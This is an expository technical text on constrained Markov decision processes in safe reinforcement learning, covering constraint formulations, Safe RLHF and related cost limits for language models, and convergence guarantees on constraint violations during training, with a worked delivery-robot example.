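$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

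This is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), whose theory comes from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. A policy is feasible if its expected total cost is at most $d$. Geibel and Wysotzki's limit on failure probability is a special case in which the cost is their undiscounted signal for entering an error state.

Designers can also give each kind of harm its own cost and its own limit, such as an average of two scratches and 0.01 wrecks per run. They then don't have to decide how many scratches are as bad as a wreck, but they must choose limits that some policy can meet. If LEDGE and CHUTE were the only routes, no policy could keep wrecks down to an average of 0.01 per run.

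### Why this became the usual formulation

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the popularity of CMDPs by the form of the cost, which is a discounted sum just like the return. If reward and cost have the same discount factor, then for any price $\lambda$ per unit of cost,

$$J(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, c(s_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

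The right-hand side is an ordinary expected return with a reduced reward, so any standard algorithm can maximize it. The remaining task is to find the right Lagrange multiplier, which sets how much each unit of cost reduces the reward.

The second reason is that computers can solve small problems of this kind exactly. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Then

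$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a), \qquad J_c(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c(s,a)$$

Both are linear in $x$. The visit frequencies must also be consistent with each other, because the agent can only be in a state if it started there or came from another state. If $\rho(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, this means

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')\, x(s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s$$

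These conditions are linear too, so finding the best frequencies is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. The policy follows from the frequencies: in state $s$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$. (The survey by Kushwaha and colleagues multiplies the frequencies by $1-\gamma$ but leaves this factor out of the return and the cost. Read literally, its program would allow 100 times the intended cost when $\gamma$ is 0.99.)

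Unlike an agent under a cap on variance, an agent in a CMDP doesn't need to remember what happened earlier in the run. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) cites Altman's theorem that if any policy is feasible, some optimal policy depends only on the present state. The paper also says that CMDPs were not yet very popular in reinforcement learning, because nobody knew how to extend the linear program to unknown environments or very large state spaces. Methods based on the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ have since solved much of this problem, and Kushwaha and colleagues now call CMDPs the prevalent formalism.

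### The best policy tosses a coin

For the four routes, let a wreck cost 1 and set the limit at 0.01. The visit frequencies are then just the probabilities of choosing each route, and the linear program is

$$\max \; 9.8\,x_{\text{LEDGE}} + 9\,x_{\text{CROWD}} + 8\,x_{\text{DETOUR}} + 3\,x_{\text{CHUTE}}$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad 0.02\,x_{\text{LEDGE}} + x_{\text{CHUTE}} \le 0.01$$

where the four probabilities sum to 1. The solution is the coin toss between LEDGE and CROWD that Geibel and Wysotzki's search missed, with an expected return of 9.4.

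No policy within the cost limit has a higher expected return than the coin toss. With a penalty of 40 per wreck, LEDGE is worth $9.8 - 40 \times 0.02 = 9$, CROWD 9, DETOUR 8 and CHUTE $-37$. Every policy therefore satisfies $J - 40 J_c \le 9$, so a policy with an expected cost of at most 0.01 has an expected return of at most $9 + 40 \times 0.01 = 9.4$, which the coin toss achieves.

An optimal policy may have to randomize even with a single cost limit, as in the example of the routes. Kushwaha and colleagues write this about problems with multiple constraints. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more nonzero variables than constraints, not counting the requirement that variables be nonnegative. The linear program for a CMDP has one constraint per state, on the visit frequencies, and one per cost limit. Each visited state needs at least one action, so a single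 cost limit adds at most one more action in total. The agent therefore needs to randomize in at most one state.

A fixed penalty for wrecks would not reliably produce the coin toss. If the penalty is exactly 40, every mixture of the two routes is equally good, including mixtures that break the limit, and at any other penalty the robot always takes the same route. A limit, unlike a penalty, also needs no adjustment if the ledge is more or less dangerous than the designers thought. For example, if one crossing in 25 ends in a fall, the robot can still take LEDGE in a quarter of its runs without breaking the limit.

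The optimal policy still wrecks the robot once in a hundred runs. A service that makes 10,000 deliveries a year would lose about 100 robots while complying with the limit. The agent also has no reason to stay below the limit, because it can increase its return by incurring more cost, up to the limit.

### What an average hides

Suppose that the limit is an average of 1 scratch per run. One policy scratches the robot once in every run. Another scratches it 100 times in one run out of a hundred and never in the others. Both policies have an expected cost of 1, so both meet the limit and are equally safe under a CMDP. A CVaR limit on cost would distinguish them, since the worst 1% of runs have a cost of 1 under the first policy and 100 under the second.

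Harm can also fall on the same group of people every time. Instead of tossing a coin, the delivery service could use LEDGE for all customers in the north of the city and CROWD for those in the south. If each group places half the orders, the expected return is still 9.4 and the failure probability still 0.01, but every lost parcel belongs to somebody in the north. Designers who object to this can set a separate limit of 0.01 for each group. The robot would then have to toss a coin for every order, which in this example would not lower the expected return.

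The same applies to starting states, because $J_c$ averages over them, and the optimal policy of a CMDP concentrates harm in the starts where it adds the most return. Suppose that one order in a hundred comes from a remote depot, where a chute returns 60 points more than the only safe route but always destroys the robot. Each wreck there gains 60 points, compared with 40 on LEDGE. The best policy therefore has all its permitted wrecks at the remote depot, destroying a robot on every order from there and taking CROWD for all the others.

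Replacing the expected cost with a measure of risk doesn't help if the measure is averaged over starting states. Zhang and Weng compute the CVaR for each starting state and then take the mean, which they call the more cautious choice. However, they compare it with the CVaR of an average across starting states, which no single run produces. If 5% of runs start where the return is always 0 and the rest start where it is always 10, the mean of the 5% CVaRs is 9.5, even though the worst 5% of all runs return 0.

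### Expectation, probability and certainty

Designers who find a limit on average cost too weak can require the limit to hold with high probability, in every run, or at every step. The table applies these requirements to a robot that crosses three streets per run and has a budget of 3.

| Cost of a run | Mean total at most 3 | Total at most 3 in 95% of runs | Total at most 3 in every run | At most 1 on every street |
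|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on each street | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 on the first street, then 0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2 in 96% of runs, 27 in 4% | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0 in 90% of runs, 30 in 10% | yes | no | no | no |
| 0 in 96% of runs, 100 in 4% | no | yes | no | no |

The last two rows show that neither an average limit nor a probability limit implies the other. The probability limit does not depend on how far a run exceeds the threshold, just as VaR does not depend on the size of the worst losses. The average limit gives some protection against large totals. If costs are never negative and the mean total is at most 3, at most 10% of runs can have a total of 30 or more.

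Requiring a constraint to hold with certainty at every step suits hazards where a single violation can cause the damage. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose motors can break if the torque exceeds a maximum even once. They suggest building such a limit into a CMDP by sending the agent to a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty. This brings back the problem with penalties, because risking a violation can still be worthwhile for the agent if violations are rare enough.

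### Seven formulations and how they relate

Wachi and colleagues sort the literature into seven problems. In all of them the agent maximizes expected return, and only the constraint differs. In the constraints, $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $\Phi$ is the dangerous region, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

| Problem | What it limits | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
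| 1 | Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t] \le d$ |
| 2 | Expected discounted visits to the dangerous region | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbb{I}(s_t \in \Phi)] \le d$ |
| 3 | Failure probability | $\Pr(s_t \in \Phi \text{ for some } t) \le d$ |
| 4 | Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t] \le d_t$ for every $t$ |
| 5 | Total cost, with certainty | $\Pr(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le d) = 1$ |
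| 6 | Cost at each step, with certainty | $\Pr(c_t \le d) = 1$ for every $t$ |
| 7 | The same, with a limit that changes over time | $\Pr(c_t \le d_t) = 1$ for every $t$ |

Most of the differences between the problems disappear on the four routes because harm can occur in only one step. With a limit of 0.01 and no discounting, Problems 1 to 4 all allow the coin toss, which has a return of 9.4. Problems 5 to 7 require certainty and rule out LEDGE even as part of a mixture, so the robot always takes CROWD and earns 0.4 points less per delivery.

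Wachi and colleagues say that one problem can be transformed into another if, for every limit in the first, some limit in the second allows exactly the same policies. A conservative approximation may allow fewer policies, but none that the original forbids. Two of their transformations are straightforward. Problem 2 becomes Problem 1 if each step in the dangerous region costs 1, and Problem 6 is Problem 7 with a constant limit.

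They also use the union bound to approximate Problem 3 conservatively. Their theorem gives the approximation as Problem 4 without discounting, but Problem 4 has no discount factor, and the proof is about Problem 2. The theorem can be repaired, because Problem 4 also keeps the failure probability below $d$ if the expected cost at each step is the chance of being in the dangerous region and the limits $d_t$ add up to at most $d$.

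The remaining two claims are that Problem 1 can be transformed into Problem 4, and Problem 5 into Problem 7. Both depend on a way to turn a limit on a total into limits for each step. Wachi and colleagues conclude that Problems 4 and 7 are the most general of the seven. They consider algorithms for these two problems promising because limits on single steps are easier to handle than limits on totals.

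### The remaining budget

The idea is to keep track of how much cost the agent can still incur. The budget starts at $b_0 = d$ and changes after each step:

$$b_{t+1} = \frac{b_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

The division by $\gamma$ is there because later costs count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a budget of 10, a cost of 1 leaves 9, which covers a cost of 10 at the next step. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

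$$b_t = \gamma^{-t}\left(d - \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma^k c_k\right)$$

The next cost fits the budget if $c_t \le b_t$. Multiplying both sides by $\gamma^t$ and moving the sum to the left turns this into

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \gamma^k c_k \le d$$

If costs are never negative, this running total can't fall. It is therefore within the limit at the last step $H$ exactly when it is within the limit at every step:

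$$\sum_{k=0}^{H} \gamma^k c_k \le d \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad c_t \le b_t \text{ for every } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } H$$

In the lemma as Wachi and colleagues print it, the sum stops at $t-1$, one step too early. Suppose a run has two steps, each with a cost of 1, and the budget is 1. The cost before the last step is 1, so the run satisfies the printed condition, but its total cost is 2, which exceeds the budget. Their proof uses the full sum, so the error affects only the lemma's statement.

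The assumption that costs are never negative matters. With a budget of 3, a cost of 5 followed by a cost of $-5$ gives an acceptable total of 0, even though the first step breaks its limit.

### Do total limits reduce to step limits?

Suppose a robot crosses two streets, each with a smooth road that costs 0 and a rough shortcut that costs 1. A total limit of 1 lets it take either shortcut but not both. Separate limits for each step must have $d_0 \ge 1$ to allow the first shortcut and $d_1 \ge 1$ to allow the second, but then the robot may take both. Therefore, no pair of fixed limits allows the same policies as the total limit. Nothing in the example is random, so it is a counterexample to both claims if the limits $d_t$ must be numbers chosen in advance.

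The claim about certainty becomes true if the limit at each step is the remaining budget $b_t$, which depends on what has happened in the run so far. The robot can observe its costs, so designers can add the budget to the state, much as Bäuerle and Ott add the reward collected so far. The robot then takes the second shortcut only if it hasn't taken the first. None of the seven problems requires the total to stay within the limit in, say, 95% of runs. With the budget in the state, designers can add this requirement by labelling every state with a negative budget as dangerous and limiting the failure probability to 5%.

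The claim about expected cost is harder to rescue. Wachi and colleagues set the limit for each step at $\mathbb{E}_\pi[b_t]$, the expected remaining budget under the policy itself. The arithmetic is correct, as the expected total is within the limit exactly when each expected cost is within the expected budget. But different policies then face different limits:

| Policy | Expected costs | Limits $\mathbb{E}_\pi[b_t]$ | Within the limits |
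|---|---|---|---|
| First shortcut only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | yes |
| Second shortcut only | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | yes |
| Both shortcuts | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | no |

The paper defines Problem 4 with one list of limits for all policies, but the limits in its result depend on the policy. The result therefore restates Problem 1 and doesn't show that Problem 1 is a special case of Problem 4. An algorithm that needs the limits as input can't use the result, because the limits are known only once the policy is known.

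Designers can still split the total limit into fixed limits for each step, as long as $\sum_t \gamma^t d_t \le d$. This approximation is conservative and can reduce the agent's return. Suppose the first shortcut gains 10 points and the second gains 2. Under a total limit of 1, the robot always takes the first shortcut and gains 10. With a limit of 0.5 on each street, it can take each shortcut only half the time and gains 6 on average. To avoid this loss, the designers would have to know beforehand which shortcut gains more. Chow and colleagues describe the same trade-off in earlier methods that replace a total limit with step limits. These methods make the agent's problem easier and keep its policies safe even during training, but the policies may be overcautious.

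### Limits on harm in language models

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The state is the user's prompt, and the whole response usually counts as a single action, so a run has only one step.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought CMDPs into this process. They asked people to judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately, and trained a reward model on the first set of judgments and a cost model on the second. The cost model gives harmful responses a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. Their original aim was a cost of at most 0 for every response to every prompt. Since this is difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the expected cost instead:

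$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[R(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[C(x,y)\right] \le d$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's response, and $R$ and $C$ are the outputs of the reward model and the cost model.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the new model more helpful, so the improvement did not come just from refusing to answer. It can't be attributed to the limit alone, because the later rounds also added prompts from people who had deliberately tried to provoke harmful responses. A comparison with seven fixed penalties on cost, ranging from 0.01 to 100, is a better test of the limit. Very high and very low penalties improved one goal but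 worsened the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than the limit.

The expected-cost limit is still in use. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as the standard constrained objective for RLHF. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) starts from the same limit but proposes a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates its response.

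The average cost is even less informative when costs can be negative. The delivery robot's safe deliveries cost 0, so they lower the average but can't cancel the cost of a wreck. A very harmless response can have a negative cost, which can cancel the positive cost of a harmful one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In its example, one response has a cost of $-10$ and another has a cost of 5. The average is $-2.5$, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though the second response is harmful.

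Their remedy is to count only the positive part of the cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[\max(C(x,y),\, 0)\right] \le 0$$

An average of numbers that are never negative can be 0 only if all of them are (apart from cases with zero probability). The condition therefore restores the original aim of no harmful responses at all. In the example, the average becomes 2.5 and the model fails. Peng and colleagues compared the two limits on two small models:

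| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None of these | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | Positive part only | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None of these | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Positive part only | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

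With Safe RLHF, Llama-3.2-3B had an average cost far below 0, yet the cost model classified 23% of its responses as harmful. Counting only the positive part of the cost reduced this to 9% without making the model less helpful. In practice, the method penalizes harmful responses with a weight that grows during training up to a maximum, so it can't guarantee that its constraint is met. The GPT-4 figures are also much lower than the cost model's. Part of the gap may come from the different test prompts, but training against a cost model also favours responses that this model rates as safe.

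*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference. The new model should be no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost. Harmless responses can't cancel harmful ones under this rule, because the chance of a cost above 0 has its own limit. However, the protection depends on the reference. If 5% of the reference costs are above 0, a model with 5% harmful responses can pass.

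Another difficulty is that developers can only estimate the average cost from a sample of responses. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) keep the limit on expected cost but require their procedure to meet it with probability at least $1-\delta$. A 90% guarantee therefore means that the procedure has at most a 10% chance of releasing a model whose average cost is too high. It does not mean that 90% of responses are harmless, because the probability concerns the data used for training and testing.

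They first train a model under a stricter limit than necessary, and then test it on $m$ prompts they have set aside. From the mean cost $\bar C$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of these responses, they compute an upper bound on the true average:

$$U = \bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\, \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution, about 1.28 for large samples when $\delta = 0.1$. They release the model only if $U$ is within the limit, and otherwise the procedure reports that it found no solution. Suppose that the limit is 0, the mean cost is $-0.5$ and the standard deviation is 10. With 4,000 test prompts the bound is about $-0.3$ and the model passes. With 400 it is about 0.14 and the model fails, although its mean cost is the same. (The printed algorithm always compares the bound with 0, which is correct only if the limit is 0. For a limit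 of $-12$, it would accept a model with an average cost of $-1$.)

In 30 trials with $\delta = 0.1$, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. This agrees with the guarantee, but every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show how well the test detects unsafe models. In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues ran only one trial for each of five limits from 0 down to $-12$. Their method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

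The guarantee assumes that the mean cost of the sample is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples. It also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, for example when users rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. Since every cost in the test comes from the cost model, the test can't detect harm that the cost model misses.

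The test covers only the finished model, which would not be enough for a robot that learns on real streets.

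## What a guarantee of safe convergence promises

A robot that learns on real streets runs a long series of policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \dots$, one per episode, and can do harm with any of them. The definitions so far apply to one policy at a time, whereas safe convergence means that the policies in this series, or their average, approach a feasible policy as training goes on. The term describes only when a constraint holds, so designers can combine it with a cap on variance, a limit on failure probability or any of the seven constraints listed by Wachi and colleagues.

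To treat all these cases alike, let $v_k$ be the violation in episode $k$, the amount by which $\pi_k$ exceeds its limit. It is negative if the policy is below the limit. For a limit $d$ on expected cost, $v_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d$. If a wreck costs 1 and $d = 0.01$, the violation is 0.99 for CHUTE, 0.01 for LEDGE and $-0.01$ for CROWD and DETOUR.

### Convergence and finite training

Suppose a robot takes CHUTE on its first 1,000 deliveries and from then on chooses between LEDGE and CROWD by coin toss, which meets the limit exactly. Its policies converge to a feasible one, but only after 1,000 wrecks. They would converge to the same policy after a million, because changing finitely many terms of a sequence never changes where it converges. A theorem that describes only the end point is therefore compatible with any amount of harm during any finite stretch of training, which includes all real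 training.

Averaging doesn't change this. After $K$ episodes (with $K$ above 1,000), the robot's average violation is $990/K$, which also tends to zero. After a million episodes the average is below 0.001, but the same 1,000 robots have still been wrecked.

A rate of convergence is more useful. If a theorem guarantees that every policy after episode 5,000 exceeds the limit by at most 0.001, the designers know that the robot no longer uses CHUTE after that point. The violations before then add up to at most $5{,}000 \times 0.99 = 4{,}950$. This bound is crude, and it becomes less useful as convergence gets slower.

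### Five guarantees, from weakest to strongest

Let $[v]_+$ stand for the excess, which is $v$ if the violation is positive and 0 otherwise. Researchers prove five main kinds of guarantee:

| Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|
| The average of the iterates becomes feasible | $\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K v_k\right]_+ \to 0$ |
| Total excess grows more slowly than the number of episodes | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K [v_k]_+ \to 0$ |
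| The last iterate becomes feasible | $[v_k]_+ \to 0$ |
| Total excess is bounded | $\sum_{k=1}^{K} [v_k]_+ \le C$ for every $K$ |
| Every iterate is feasible | $v_k \le 0$ for every $k$ |

Each guarantee implies all the ones above it. If every iterate is feasible, the total excess is zero. If the total is bounded, the individual excesses must shrink to zero, since otherwise they would add up to more than any bound. If the excesses shrink to zero, so does their average. And the average violation can't be larger than the average excess.

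The "average of the iterates" is a mixture policy, which picks one of the $K$ training policies at random before each run. Its expected cost and failure probability are the averages of those policies' values. Its return variance can exceed the average of theirs, so a mixture of LEDGE and DETOUR can break a variance cap that each route satisfies.

Five sequences of violations show that no two guarantees are equivalent:

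| Violation in episode $t$ | Episodes over the limit, of 10,000 | Total excess | Strongest guarantee met |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+1, -1, +1, -1, \dots$ | 5,000 | 5,000 | Average feasible |
| 1 if $t$ is a square number, otherwise 0 | 100 | 100 | Total grows more slowly than $K$ |
| $1/\sqrt{t}$ | 10,000 | about 199 | Last iterate feasible |
| $1/t^2$ | 10,000 | about 1.6 | Total bounded |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Every iterate feasible |

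In the alternating sequence, the violations average zero, but half the episodes exceed the limit however long training lasts. A violation of $1/\sqrt{t}$ tends to zero, but its sum reaches about 199 over 10,000 episodes and roughly doubles each time the number of episodes quadruples. That sequence exceeds the limit in every episode, while the sequence with the square numbers exceeds it in only one episode out of a hundred, so a stronger guarantee does not imply fewer unsafe episodes.

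### Safe episodes that pay for unsafe ones

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguished two ways to add up violations:

$$\sum_{k=1}^K v_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^K [v_k]_+$$

Safe episodes cancel unsafe ones in the sum on the left, while the sum on the right counts only excesses. In the alternating sequence, the first sum never rises above 1, but the second grows by 1 every two episodes. If a paper uses the first sum, an agent it reports as having "constant violation" may therefore be unsafe in half of its episodes.

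Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms for agents that do not know their environment. Two of them solve a linear program before each episode, using optimistic estimates, and their total excess grows no faster than about $\sqrt{K}$. The other two adjust a Lagrange multiplier, as many practical algorithms do, which takes much less computation. For these two, they could bound only the cancelling total, also at about $\sqrt{K}$, and they left open whether a stronger bound was possible.

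The cancelling total is the right measure when only total harm matters, because the expected cost of all $K$ episodes together is $Kd + \sum v_k$, so a bound on the cancelling total also bounds total harm. If the robot alternates between LEDGE and CROWD, its violations are $+0.01$ and $-0.01$. The owner loses as many robots per year, on average, as if the robot chose between the two by tossing a coin in each episode, and so has no reason to prefer the coin. But a customer whose parcel always goes out on a LEDGE day would prefer it, as would anyone entitled to the limit in each episode. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) also reject cancellation in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, arguing that driving too carefully in the next episode does not make up for crashing a car into a wall.

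They also show that cancellation happens in practice. On a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, a standard Lagrangian algorithm had a lower cancelling total than their own method, but its policies kept swinging above and below the limit throughout training. Changing the learning rate affected the speed of the swings but not their size.

Their own method damps the swings, and they prove that its total excess grows no faster than about $K^{13/14}$. This was the first such proof for an efficient algorithm that updates the policy and the multiplier together. But the bound on the average excess shrinks slowly, like $K^{-1/14}$, so halving it takes $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ times as many episodes. In simulations the method did better than the bound, with settings that Müller and colleagues chose by experiment instead of from the theorem. An earlier method,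 from *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023), has a bound of about $\sqrt{K}$ without cancellation, but needs more computation in each episode.

A bound on total excess also limits the number of seriously unsafe episodes. If $n$ episodes each exceed the limit by at least $\varepsilon$, the total excess is at least $n\varepsilon$, so a total of 199 allows at most 1,990 episodes with an excess of 0.1 or more. With violations of $1/\sqrt{t}$, there are only 100 such episodes. To make most episodes strictly safe, designers can set the agent a limit of $d - \varepsilon$. An episode that exceeds this stricter limit by less than $\varepsilon$ still meets the real limit of $d$. If the total excess over the stricter limit grows like $\sqrt{K}$ and we ignore constants, a margin of 0.1 over 10,000 episodes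 leaves at most 1,000 episodes over the real limit.

### The slack of the safest policy

The number of episodes that an agent needs to find a good policy is called the sample complexity. Liu, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, determine it for two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy that the algorithm returns may exceed the cost limit by $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the limit at all. Either way, its expected return may be up to $\varepsilon$ below that of the best feasible policy. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, with rewards and costs between 0 and 1 at each step, the agent needs about

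$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ episodes (relaxed)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2 \zeta^2} \;\text{ episodes (strict)}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. The symbol $\zeta$ stands for the Slater constant, the slack of the safest policy:

$$\zeta = \max_\pi \left(d - J_c(\pi)\right)$$

The slack matters because the agent only has estimates of the costs. To be sure of meeting the limit $d$, it has to aim for a stricter limit $d - \Delta$, which lowers its return. To see by how much, take the best feasible policy and replace it with the safest policy in a share $\Delta/\zeta$ of runs. The expected cost of this mixture is at most

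$$\left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\right) d + \frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\,(d - \zeta) = d - \Delta$$

so it meets the stricter limit. Since returns lie between 0 and $H$, the mixture loses at most $H\Delta/\zeta$. To keep this loss below $\varepsilon/2$, the agent can use a margin of $\Delta = \varepsilon\zeta/(2H)$. It must then learn the costs to within about $\Delta$ instead of $\varepsilon$. Putting $\Delta$ in place of $\varepsilon$ in the relaxed formula gives the strict one, apart from a factor of 4.

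With a limit of 0.01 wrecks per delivery, the slack $\zeta$ is 0.01, because CROWD never wrecks the robot. A robot that aims for 0.005 takes LEDGE in a quarter of its runs and has an expected return of 9.2 instead of 9.4. If the designers lower the limit from 0.1 to 0.01, the slack shrinks by a factor of ten, and the strict formula requires a hundred times as many episodes. If they set the limit at 0, no policy has any slack, because costs are never negative, and the required number of episodes becomes infinite. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a requirement that the robot never be wrecked.

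Both results match known lower bounds, so no algorithm can do much better. The relaxed result matches the lower bound for learning without any constraint. The strict result matches the lower bound for an agent that can try any action in any state in a simulator, which makes learning easier.

The "zero violation" in the strict result applies to the returned policy, which is the average of all the training policies. The proof shows that, apart from an optimization error that more computation can reduce, the cancelling total after $K$ episodes is at most about $C\sqrt{K} - \Delta K$, where $C$ depends on the size of the problem. The agent's mistakes add at most $C\sqrt{K}$, and the safety margin subtracts $\Delta$ in every episode, so the total eventually reaches zero.

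Suppose $C = 1$, $\Delta = 0.01$ and the total equals this bound. The total then reaches zero after 10,000 episodes. But the violation in episode $k$ is about $1/(2\sqrt{k}) - 0.01$, which is positive for the first 2,500 episodes. Those episodes have a total excess of 25, which the remaining 7,500 cancel by staying below the limit. The average policy is exactly feasible, but each time a user runs it, there is a one-in-four chance of getting a policy that exceeds the limit.

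The algorithm also takes $\zeta$ as an input, so somebody has to know how much slack there is before the agent starts to learn.

### Guarantees for the final policy

Most developers deploy the last policy rather than an average. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* that using the mixture requires storing every policy from training. Averaging their parameters gives a single policy, but the mixture's guarantee does not apply to it.

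The last policy is harder to control because Lagrangian methods tend to swing around the solution. Like Müller and colleagues, Tran and colleagues damp the swings by giving the policy a bonus for acting randomly and pulling the multiplier towards zero, both with a strength $\tau$. Training then settles at a point slightly away from the true solution. A smaller $\tau$ brings this point closer but slows learning, so high accuracy takes many episodes. The proof by Müller and colleagues requires $\tau$ to shrink like $\varepsilon^2$, while a tighter argument by Tran and colleagues only requires it to shrink like $\varepsilon$.

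They compare their rates with those of other methods that explore an unknown environment, including a 2024 method by Kitamura and colleagues. For environments with a small, finite set of states, the number of episodes grows as follows when the final policy must be within about $\varepsilon$ of both the best return and the cost limit:

| Method | Episodes | Increase if $\varepsilon$ is halved |
|---|---|---|
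| Müller and colleagues (2024) | $\varepsilon^{-14}$ | 16,384 times |
| Tran and colleagues, new data for each policy | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ | 1,024 times |
| Kitamura and colleagues | $\varepsilon^{-7}$ | 128 times |
| Tran and colleagues, reusing all earlier data | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | 64 times |
| Lower bound for any method | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times |

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) also reaches $\varepsilon^{-6}$. Its method starts with a large safety margin and reduces it over time. The total excess, counted without cancellation, then stays nearly constant during training, which is much better than growth like $K^{0.93}$. The margin lowers the return by at most about $H/\zeta$ times its size, the same factor as in the mixture argument above.

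The main advance by Tran and colleagues is that their result holds even when the set of states is large. In a linear CMDP, rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features, such as a robot's speed and its distance from the edge. The number of episodes then depends on the number of features, not the number of states. They prove a similar result for more general functions, provided that the agent's class of functions can represent the values it has to learn.

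These results also depend strongly on the slack. With reused data and a policy class that can represent every update exactly, the number of episodes grows like $H^{16}/(\zeta^6 \varepsilon^6)$. Reducing the slack from 0.1 to 0.01 would multiply that number by a million, compared with a hundred for the average policy in the strict result by Liu and colleagues. These are upper bounds, so a real agent may need far fewer episodes, but nobody could use them to plan a training run on a real robot.

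If the policy class cannot represent the updates exactly, more training doesn't remove the error. An error of $\epsilon_{\text{act}}$ in each update adds a term of about

$$\frac{H^{5/3}}{\zeta^{1/3}}\, \epsilon_{\text{act}}^{1/3}$$

to the final violation. With 10 steps, a slack of 1 and an update error of only 0.001, this term is about 4.6, on a scale where the total cost of a run is at most 10. Tran and colleagues tested the method only on a small synthetic problem, where the damped version fluctuated much less than the undamped one.

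The theorem covers only the last policy of a run whose length and settings the designers have chosen for a particular $\varepsilon$, and even that policy may exceed the limit by about $\varepsilon$. It does not bound the violations of the policies the agent ran earlier.

### Zero violation in every episode

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves the strongest of the five guarantees. It studies agents with several rewards, such as speed and low energy use, which a user can weight. With high probability, every policy the agent runs during training and the policy it returns meet every safety constraint. The shortfall in performance shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes.

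Their agent must know a strictly safe policy and its expected costs before it starts, and it falls back on this policy whenever its estimates are too uncertain. The bound on the shortfall grows with the inverse square of the known policy's slack, which may be much smaller than the slack of the safest policy. The number of episodes needed for a given shortfall therefore grows with the inverse fourth power of the known policy's slack. If that slack drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the agent needs up to 10,000 times as many episodes.

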